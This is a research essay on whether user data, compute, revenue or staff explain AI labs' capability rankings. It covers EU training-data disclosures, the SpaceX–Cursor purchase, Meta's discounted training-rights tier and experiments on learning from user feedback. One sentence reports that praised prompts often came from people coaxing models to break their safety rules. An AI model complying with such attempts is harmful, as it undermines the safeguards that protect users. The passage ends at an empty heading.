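This result is fragile. If Google had more users than Meta, and Claude more than Grok, the rankings by users and by computing power differ only in whether Meta or Anthropic comes third. Those two labs' intervals for computing power overlap so much that their true order could be the reverse, which would make the two rankings identical. The intervals also allow Google and Anthropic to swap places, which would raise the 0.2 in the bottom row to 0.6. Five labs are also too few for any of these coefficients to reach the usual standard of significance.

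The estimates also vary in quality, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. OpenAI's is the most reliable of the four largest because the company has published how much electrical power its computers use. Anthropic's rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI at 1.9. OpenAI had an interest in looking bigger, and *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes how it used the gap as a selling point. Google and Meta own far more chips than the table shows, but they also use them for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI had to guess the share that goes to their AI labs, with a range of 32% to 67% for Google and about 33% to 80% for Meta.

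A developer's total computing power also doesn't show how much is left for research. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving its users. Serving a huge free audience left it with fewer chips for research, as it did at Google. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. If its research share was 60%, Anthropic would have had about 68% as much computing power as OpenAI overall, but 82% as much for research.

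The amount of computing used to train an individual model is a poor guide to its capability. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for four models, measured in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Release | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
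| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used about 7.6 times as much computing power and scored 2.9 points lower. Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the computing power. The later models could benefit from newer methods, and perhaps from copying rivals' answers. Labs also use much of their research computing power on experiments rather than final training runs. They can waste a lot of computing power, but can also save a lot by learning from other labs' experiments.

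OpenAI ranks above Anthropic in both spending and power, but the gap in spending is wider. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, or 42% as much, whereas Anthropic is about three quarters of OpenAI's size in the power figures. This may be because Anthropic paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year. OpenAI's total research and development costs were about $19 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion on a category made up mostly of shared AI research, so Google and OpenAI may have had similar research budgets despite their different ranks.

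By late 2026, Anthropic had nearly caught up with OpenAI in spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. More computing power may have helped it get there, but Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI at the start of the year, so computing power can't be the whole explanation.

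Staff are the hardest of these factors to compare, because labs seldom publish how many researchers they have. One set of figures based on press reports shows total headcount growing about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold a year at Anthropic. But market research firms have put OpenAI's headcount at about twice the press figure, and both counts include sales and office staff. Even an exact count would not show differences in skill. Meta's recovery after it reorganised its AI division suggests that who the researchers are and how they work can matter a lot, but Meta also bought more computing power at the same time.

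### From customers to chips

Users can help a lab buy computing power even if it never trains on their conversations. OpenAI's computers used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has put annualised revenue at $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion for the same years, so power use and revenue both roughly tripled each year. OpenAI also paid for computing with money from investors, who were betting on the same growth in customers.

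With $20 billion in annual revenue and about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users, OpenAI earned an average of about $24 a year per user. That average includes what businesses pay, so a typical consumer brings in less, and most consumers pay nothing.

Anthropic has a much smaller consumer audience than OpenAI or Google. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. Yet *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is about $68 billion at an annual rate. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since first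 passing $1 billion annualised, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI since it passed the same mark, although Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025.

A few thousand business customers can be worth more than a large free audience. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has 11,900 customers above $100,000, which together bring in at least $1.19 billion. If the threshold is annual, OpenAI would need about 50 million users at its 2025 average revenue per user to earn as much. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from per-token charges and a smaller part from subscriptions. A company that runs coding agents all day therefore pays for all of that use, whereas a free user takes up the lab's computing power and pays nothing.

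Anthropic's contract terms keep its business customers' data out of its next model, but much of those customers' money pays for the chips and salaries needed to build it. For these customers at least, revenue explains Anthropic's rise in 2026 more easily than data does.

Revenue explains Anthropic's earlier progress less well. Its 2025 revenue was about $4.5 billion, less than its cloud computing bill alone, and it projected a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and similar items (Epoch AI takes both figures from press reports). Investors covered the difference. MarketWatch reports that in the first nine months of 2026, revenue of $33.2 billion covered all but $1.26 billion of Anthropic's operating expenses, more than half of which were for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131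 billion on hand.

Anthropic's revenue growth also followed improvements in its models. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had brought Anthropic's models almost level with OpenAI's. A better model can bring in revenue, which pays for the computing power to build an even better one. This would make users and capability rise together even if user data did nothing to improve the models.

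Revenue alone doesn't determine rank either. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet Chinese labs held three of the top seven places on the ECI in September 2026, with Moonshot third. Their investors or parent companies could pay for training, and they could learn from published research and rivals' models. A lab seems to need far less revenue to stay within months of the frontier than to lead it.

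### Models that the public had not used

Capability rankings cover released models, so they can miss a lab's best work. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In a June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI judged that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

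According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased mathematics model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model had no public users who could have shown it how to do this work.

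Mythos Preview and the mathematics model show that a model can become very capable without users of its own. But Anthropic and OpenAI both had years of experience with earlier public models. Anthropic could draw on programmers' sessions with Claude Code where its terms allowed, and OpenAI could draw on conversations from hundreds of millions of people. It is therefore unclear how capable the two models would have been if their developers had never released anything.

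This reply is more convincing for Mythos Preview than for the mathematics model. Exploiting a software flaw takes many of the same skills as repairing one, and from late August 2025 Anthropic's new terms let it train on Claude Code sessions from consumers who left sharing on. That gave Anthropic at most about seven months of these sessions before Mythos Preview appeared. Few ChatGPT users ask for a proof of an open research problem, and fewer still could tell whether the proof was right. A lab can generate such problems itself, and a computer can check many of the proofs. Users may have improved the underlying model in other ways, but its skill at research mathematics probably didn't come from them.

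PaLM is a purer test because Google had no public chatbot when it trained that model. DeepMind had none either when it trained Chinchilla, another unreleased model from spring 2022, which scored 111.0 on the ECI. Both labs came fairly close to GPT-3.5 without chatbot users. But most of a model's ability then came from pre-training on existing text. Reinforcement learning matters much more now, so the same test might give a different result today.

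### Employees as a substitute for users

A lab's own staff, like the OpenAI team that worked with Astra before its release, can supply some of the same records as public users. The lab can keep the full record, including the code and tests, without asking a customer for permission.

OpenAI researchers' internal use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI, which measures it by what an outside customer would pay for the same work. If 1,000 researchers each gave agents 50 tasks a day, and one task in a hundred made a good training problem, the lab would have 500 new problems a day, as many as in the earlier example of 100,000 programmers using a public coding agent.

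Employees can't replace every kind of user. AI researchers rarely ask a model for help with a tax form, a sick child or a small shop's accounts, so records of their use won't reveal many of the faults that ordinary customers would encounter. Those records are most useful for improving models at software and AI research, the skills that help a lab build its next model.

Anthropic's business plan depends on this kind of improvement. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI do the work of improving AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If it works, agents could propose training methods, write problems and check results with less help from employees or customers. Outside users' data would then matter less for capability.

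Customers' money would still matter, because agents that do research need chips. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027. Williams calculates that its annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. A lab whose models improved entirely through its own research would still need customers on that scale, or investors willing to pay instead.

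## What labs disclose about user data, and what they pay to get it

Users bring a lab revenue, and nearly every large lab also trains on what they write. Privacy policies show what a company may do with conversations, but seldom whether it did so for a particular model. European law now requires more specific disclosure.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission supplies a standard form. The duty began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the EU market when the duty began.

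The form's section on user data has two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the company trained the model on users' interactions with it, such as their prompts. The second is whether the company trained the model on data from users' interactions with its other services or products. A company that answers yes must name those services and give the kinds of data, such as text or images.

### Six labs' answers

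The table covers six filings: Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family; Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark; OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026); Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5; SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6; and Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for the small model Ministral 3 8B.

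Google answered only three of the form's six questions about data sources, according to *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* by Maynard, who collects the filings in a public dataset. The "yes" entries for Google in the table therefore come from its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The card lists both data from users of Google's products and users' interactions with the model, as quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

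| Lab and model | Trained on interactions with the model? | Trained on data from other services or products? | Sources named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Yes (model card) | Yes (model card) | Chats with Gemini Apps |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Facebook and Instagram |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No | Yes | ChatGPT and Codex |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Yes | Feedback reports, and chats and coding sessions that users allow it to use |
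| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Conversations with Grok; Cursor workflow data for Grok 4.6 |
| Mistral AI, Ministral 3 8B | No | Yes | User interaction data, with an opt-out |

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered no to the first question and yes to the second, under which it counted conversations in ChatGPT and Codex. It filed the day before it put the model on the EU market, when few people outside the company could have used it. Mistral AI also answered no and then yes, but wrote that it had trained its model on user interaction data. Anthropic and SpaceXAI seem to count conversations with earlier models under the first question. OpenAI and Mistral AI therefore probably answered no because they read the form more strictly, and all six labs train on user data in some way.

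Anthropic also says that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal-only models.

Meta did train on some of its users' data, though it may have used that data sparingly or badly. In April 2025, Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on European adults' public posts and on people's questions to Meta AI. Its filing confirms that user data went into Muse Spark, which appeared a year later. Even with an updated Muse Spark, Meta ranked eighth on the ECI.

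### What a yes leaves out

A lab that answers yes when asked whether it trained on user data doesn't reveal how much it used or whether the data improved the model. If two labs each trained on 20 trillion tokens, one including 2 million tokens of user conversations and the other 2 trillion, both would answer yes. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard adds that nobody outside the companies audits the answers.

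The form asks for the total amount of text only in three bands, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, is in the same band as Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many.)

The wording is often vague as well. OpenAI and SpaceXAI both write that they "may use" people's interactions. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, warns in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that phrases like these leave readers unsure whether a company did anything at all.

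All six labs answered yes to at least one question, so the answers can't explain why Anthropic ranks above Meta, or Meta above Mistral. Maynard found that the Swiss project Apertus, the Polish project Bielik, and Hugging Face, which made SmolLM3, answered no. None of their models is near the frontier. But these developers also have much less computing power and money than OpenAI or Google, and few chatbot users whose conversations they could have used, so the pattern isn't clear support for the feedback loop.

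The filings that would help most don't seem to exist. In its latest count, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 other models that its researchers judged to need one. The 46 include Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out soon after Anthropic changed its consumer terms (Open Terms Archive, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). The 80 summaries include some from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax, but none from Moonshot.

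### What SpaceX said it was buying

Companies disclose more when they explain a purchase to investors. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Shortly after going public, SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, according to International Business Times' *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion to Acquire AI Coding Startup*.

In its regulatory filing, SpaceX described Cursor's records as valuable, listed "coding generation prompts, iteration cycles, and software architecture decisions", and said it expected them to improve its training, including for Grok. These are task records, and the iterations show which attempts the programmer rejected or repaired. SpaceX had a reason to make an expensive deal sound useful, but the filing was also a formal statement to investors.

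The terms help separate the value of the data from the value of the company. SpaceX could have paid $10 billion to work with Cursor as a partner instead of buying it for $60 billion. If the purchase fell through, SpaceX would owe a $1.5 billion fee and $8.5 billion in computing resources, also $10 billion in total. The two companies were already training a model together before SpaceX announced the purchase, so a partnership could evidently include joint training. The other $50 billion bought what a partner wouldn't own, such as Cursor's revenue, its product and all its future records. Data may account for some of that $50 billion, but the $10 billion option suggests that SpaceX didn't need to buy Cursor just to train with it.

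Cursor was also growing fast. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025 and later exceeded $2.6 billion, so SpaceX paid about 23 times the later figure. A buyer with no interest in training data might also have paid a high price for that growth.

### Grok before and after Cursor

Grok improved quickly once the two companies were working together. Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, and Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* describes it as trained alongside Cursor. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*.

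| Date | SpaceXAI's newest model | Rank among labs, Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 7th |
| 17 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 4th |
| 4 September 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 4th |

SpaceXAI ranked sixth on the ECI in early September, one place lower than in mid-2025, so its climb is clear on only one of the two indexes.

The change is larger on GDPval-AA, a test in which graders compare documents and analyses like those professionals produce. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives ratings of 1,085 for Grok 4.3, 1,526 for Grok 4.5 and 1,753 for Grok 4.6. If the ratings work like Arena's, graders would prefer Grok 4.5's work to Grok 4.3's about 93% of the time, and Grok 4.6's to Grok 4.5's about 79% of the time.

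The case for crediting Cursor's data is weaker than this timing suggests. SpaceXAI's EU filing names Cursor as a source only for Grok 4.6, which received anonymised "workflow data" late in training. For Grok 4.5, whose release brought the jump from seventh to fourth, the filing mentions user data without naming Cursor. It gives no amount for either model. Grok 4.5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, so even a trillion tokens from Cursor would have been less than a tenth of the total. However, a small dataset can have a large effect if a lab uses it late in training.

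Much else changed at the same time. SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 directly from Grok 4.5, and both belong to a family of models with about 1.5 trillion parameters. Size therefore doesn't explain the improvement from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, but it may explain part of the improvement over Grok 4.3. The late stage of training also ran longer for Grok 4.6 and used a better method, more engineering text, and material written by other models. Reinforcement learning covered office work, web development, computer-aided design and the low-level code that runs on AI chips.

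xAI's staff also changed. All 11 people who had founded the company with Musk had left by the end of March, and Musk hired two of Cursor's product and engineering leads that month. Working with Cursor then brought in a team that had spent years building coding tools. Even if the partnership caused all of the improvement, it could have done so through the engineers rather than the records.

Coding tests are a rough way to look for the effect of the data itself. Cursor's records should help most on tasks that resemble work in Cursor, such as those in CursorBench.

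| Coding test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.6's place among the models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7% | 69.9% | 1st |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 56.6% | 61.3% | 3rd |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7% | 26.0% | 4th |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0% | 65.9% | tied 5th |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 29.4% | 31.9% | 6th |

*Scores are for the "high" effort setting. Places use Grok 4.6's best result at any setting.*

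Grok 4.6 ranked first on CursorBench but lower on every other coding test in the table, which is the expected pattern if Cursor's records gave it a specific advantage. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take many hours, it scored 18 points below Claude Opus 5. But Cursor ran CursorBench itself with its own agent software, and SpaceXAI may simply have tuned its models to work well inside Cursor.

The gains from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 suggest the opposite. This stage of training certainly included Cursor's records, but the score on CursorBench, which tests Cursor's kind of task, rose by only 3.2 points, compared with 10.3 on Terminal-Bench and 11.9 on DeepSWE. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, and Grok 4.5 may already have gained much of the benefit of Cursor's data. Cursor's experiments on retraining its own model are better evidence than Grok's scores because they measured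 the gain directly.

### Meta's discount for training rights

Meta puts a posted price on permission to train. When it released Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026, it offered developers the same model on two tiers. Meta's *Models* explains that the company doesn't train on prompts and answers from the Standard tier, but may use those from the Contributor tier to train future models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, compared the prices:

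| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Contributor | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Discount | 92% | 95% |

With I million input tokens and O million output tokens, a Contributor saves

1.15 × I + 4.05 × O dollars.

A coding agent uses far more input than output because it sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If a session takes 40 steps and the conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the average step sends 50,000 tokens and the session sends 2 million. The model might write 50,000 tokens of output. Without any discount for repeated text, the session would cost $2.71 on the Standard tier and $0.21 on the Contributor tier, so Meta gives up $2.50 in exchange for the record of the session.

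The same session would cost about $3.38 on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Meta did not inflate its Standard price to make the discount look good. But the session would cost $0.46 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so a developer who would otherwise have used Luna saves just 25 cents by switching to Meta and letting it train on the work.

Many developers seem to have accepted the offer. MBI Deep Dives' *Bypassing RevenueBench to Buy the Feedback Loop* reports figures from OpenCode, a coding agent that works with many companies' models. After Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta's models processed more than 5 trillion tokens there in a day, and Meta's share of OpenCode's traffic rose from 25% to 40%. The figures don't separate the two tiers. The increase also followed the release of a better model, so low prices weren't the only attraction.

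Five trillion tokens a day is about 2.4 million sessions the size of the example. If all of them were on the Contributor tier at Muse Spark 1.2's prices, the discounts would total about $6 million a day, or $2.2 billion a year. Meta must be giving up much less revenue than that, because many of those developers would have chosen another model at the full price.

The amount of new text is also smaller than the total traffic, because most of the tokens are earlier parts of the same conversation, sent again. In the example, only 100,000 of 2.05 million tokens are distinct, so 5 trillion tokens of traffic a day would contain about 250 billion tokens of distinct text. That would still add up to about 10 trillion tokens in 40 days.

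The useful part may be much smaller still. If one session in a thousand yields a hard problem with working tests, as in the earlier example of 100,000 programmers, Meta would get about 2,400 such problems a day. Each would cost Meta about $2,500 in discounts at list prices, which could pay a contractor to spend days writing a coding problem. The offer makes sense as a purchase of training problems only if many more sessions are useful, if the discount costs Meta far less than it appears to, or if Meta also learns where its model fails from ordinary sessions.

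The tier probably also attracts programmers whose data is less useful to Meta. A bank with confidential code has good reason to pay the Standard price, while a student or someone working on public software has little to lose by sharing. Meta will therefore tend to get easier work, or code it could have collected from the web. Meta also sees only what passes through its model. If an agent runs the tests and sends back the results, Meta learns whether they passed, but it may never learn whether the programmer kept the change. Cursor can see whether the change was kept, because the programmer makes it in Cursor's editor.

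Contributor data can't explain much of Meta's recovery in the rankings, because Muse Spark 1.3 came out four weeks after the tier opened and Muse Wonder less than ten weeks after. According to Willison, Meta attributed Muse Spark 1.2's gains to more computing power for coding tasks and a wider range of training environments.

### Google's claim about coding traffic

Google's Sundar Pichai made the most direct claim of a feedback loop in June 2026, when Alphabet was proposing to raise $80 billion by selling shares. MBI Deep Dives quotes him as saying that Google's developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day and that this scale "creates a powerful feedback loop to improve our current and future models".

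Pichai had just described how Antigravity, Google's coding agent, sped up work inside the company, so much of the traffic may have come from Google's own engineers. If so, his claim supports the idea that labs can learn from skilled use, but not that they need public users. A start-up could not easily match Google's tens of thousands of engineers, but they are a tiny group compared with Gemini's billion users.

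He didn't say how much the loop improved any model, and he was asking investors for money. Google fell in the rankings that summer despite its three trillion tokens a day, though they may have helped it recover in the autumn.

### Paying for skilled work, or for customers

SpaceX and Meta each already had huge numbers of users when they made these offers. This suggests they expect, perhaps wrongly, that a programmer's session will be worth far more than an ordinary chat.

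They may instead have been buying mainly customers and market share. SpaceXAI offered Grok 4.6 to every Cursor user before adding it to its own consumer apps, and SpaceX's filing described the purchase as part of a plan to own computing power, models and applications together. Latecomers also often use low prices to win business. MBI Deep Dives adds that Meta reportedly expected to spend $10 billion on Anthropic's models, so a good coding model of its own would save it money even if no outside customer paid for it.

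The two-tier price seems to count against this explanation. If Meta wanted only customers, it could offer the low price to everyone. Instead it charges developers who withhold permission more than ten times as much for the same model.

Meta's lower price for users who grant training rights doesn't establish how much it values their data, because a company that placed no value on the data could still offer both prices. Businesses with confidential code will pay the full price, while students and hobbyists will take the lower one. Meta could then win price-sensitive users without cutting the price for those who can afford it, much as airlines put restrictions on cheap tickets to keep business travellers on expensive ones.

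Payments to contractors are clearer evidence, because they bring in no customers. OpenAI states that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work for GPT-6 Astra, even though a billion people used ChatGPT each week. SpaceXAI's employees and paid tutors create material when the company can't find suitable existing data, and Meta uses outside vendors to improve its datasets. DePue's estimate of $7 billion a year for purchased data suggests that such spending is common. Labs evidently believe that records of skilled work improve their models and that their own users don't supply enough of the right kind, but a lab with few users can hire the same professionals.

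## Experiments that train models on what users do

Training experiments measure how much a model gains from user data. They are more direct evidence than labs' spending on skilled work, which shows only that labs value the work. Researchers train a model further on user data, then compare it with the original or with a copy trained on something else. The lab, staff and chips are the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference.

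The kind of gain researchers measure matters because only a gain in general capability, such as skill at mathematics, would move a lab up an index like the ECI. User data may produce such a gain, but it may instead help with only one task in one product or just make users like the answers more.

### InstructGPT's 5,000 customers

InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. Hired labelers first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used the reward model to train InstructGPT with reinforcement learning.

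| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to imitate | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Ranked answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The labelers ranked between 4 and 9 answers for each of 33,207 prompts. Ranking 4 answers produces 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking 9 produces 36, so OpenAI got roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total.

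Customers supplied most of the prompts for the second and third stages, but about 40 contractors supplied the judgements. The ranked set needed only about 5,000 customers, who contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each, while ChatGPT now has more than 200,000 times that many weekly users.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful. But reinforcement learning at first lowered its scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary pre-training. InstructGPT was much better at doing what people asked, which is different from knowing more or reasoning better.

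OpenAI did learn from real prompts how customers used its models. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples per collection. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections leaned towards tasks that a computer can grade easily, such as classification, while about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A lab with no users might have misjudged what people would ask for, but a few thousand users would have been enough to find out.

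Even so, a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the labelers' answers did slightly better than both models trained on the public collections. Labelers had written nearly 90% of the prompts it was trained on, basing some of them on what people applying for access said they wanted to do. Prompts written by paid staff could therefore replace many of those from customers.

InstructGPT shows that a lab could make this improvement without a mass audience. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison between smaller and larger numbers of customers, so it is unclear whether more customers would have helped further. Later training did not have to use much more data, either. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs of answers.

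### What a user's reply adds

Paying people to judge a model's answers is expensive, so researchers have tried to infer users' judgements from what they write next. Much of this work uses WildChat, a public set of more than a million conversations that researchers collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their chat records.

Only some user replies contain a clear judgement. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort WildChat's user messages. About 27% were another attempt at the same request with some feedback, and 1.25% were praise. Many others are ambiguous. The grading instructions in *WildReward* (2026) treat "Okay, next question" as neutral, but let the grader raise or lower the score based on the answer's quality. A score adjusted this way reflects the grader's opinion rather than the user's.

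Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in two ways. In one, the model used the user's complaint to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer and was then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the other, a reward model scored the answers using a profile of the user's tastes drawn from earlier conversations. Each method had a control, which left out the complaint in the first and the profile in the second.

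| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Real users' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 34.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 35.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without the profile | 77.0 | 64.4 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with the profile | 77.9 | 64.3 | 51.3 |

*AI models judged all three tests. The last column is the percentage of answers that the judge preferred to ChatGPT's originals.*

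Most of the improvement didn't depend on the user's complaint. On AlpacaEval 2.0, rewriting raised the score by 13.8 points without the complaint and by 14.3 with it. The complaint helped more on real users' conversations, where it added 5.7 points, partly because answers score higher on this test when they suit a particular person. Suiting answers to the person would make an assistant more pleasant to use, but would probably do little for its score on a science exam. All four versions used real users' questions, so the experiment can't show whether questions written by staff would have worked as well.

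The paper also reports a gain in reasoning, with the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. This gain in general capability came from simulated users, because no public dataset contained enough examples of real people correcting a model's hard reasoning. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, and generated comments pointing to the errors. The experiment shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but it didn't test whether ordinary users can provide such corrections reliably and often enough.

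Replies can even make a model worse. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, write new answers for WildChat conversations. They then trained the small model Vicuna-7B on 20,000 of them and compared several versions on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder ones.

| Training for Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench | WildBench |
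|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Favour praised answers, avoid criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers, conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on the easy questions and the worst on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess what users left unsaid may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. On the hard questions, copying a stronger model's answers to random conversations worked best, which requires no user feedback.

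Praise was also an unreliable guide. In a second dataset, from LMArena, the prompts that led to praise were lower in quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it did.

A newer method gets more from each reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model finds each token of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message:

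A = log( P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation) ).

Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, gets a full sentence and objects. If the objection lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 0.6 to 0.3, then A = log 0.5, or about −0.69, and training makes that word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, A stays near zero and the model hardly changes.

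The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because the users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. They trained another copy on 14,000 conversations chosen at random.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
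| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

This is the best sign in these studies that real conversations can improve general capability, but the gains outside style and instruction following are small and depend on the model. A smaller version of Qwen3 gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on maths and coding.

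The comparison gives one reason to want more users, because a lab with more conversations can be more selective about which ones it trains on. The selected set came from the best 3% or so of WildChat, so building it meant sorting through roughly 670,000 conversations. At one conversation per person per month, the 9 million people who used Claude's phone app in August 2025 would have produced that many in just over two days.

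### Training for approval

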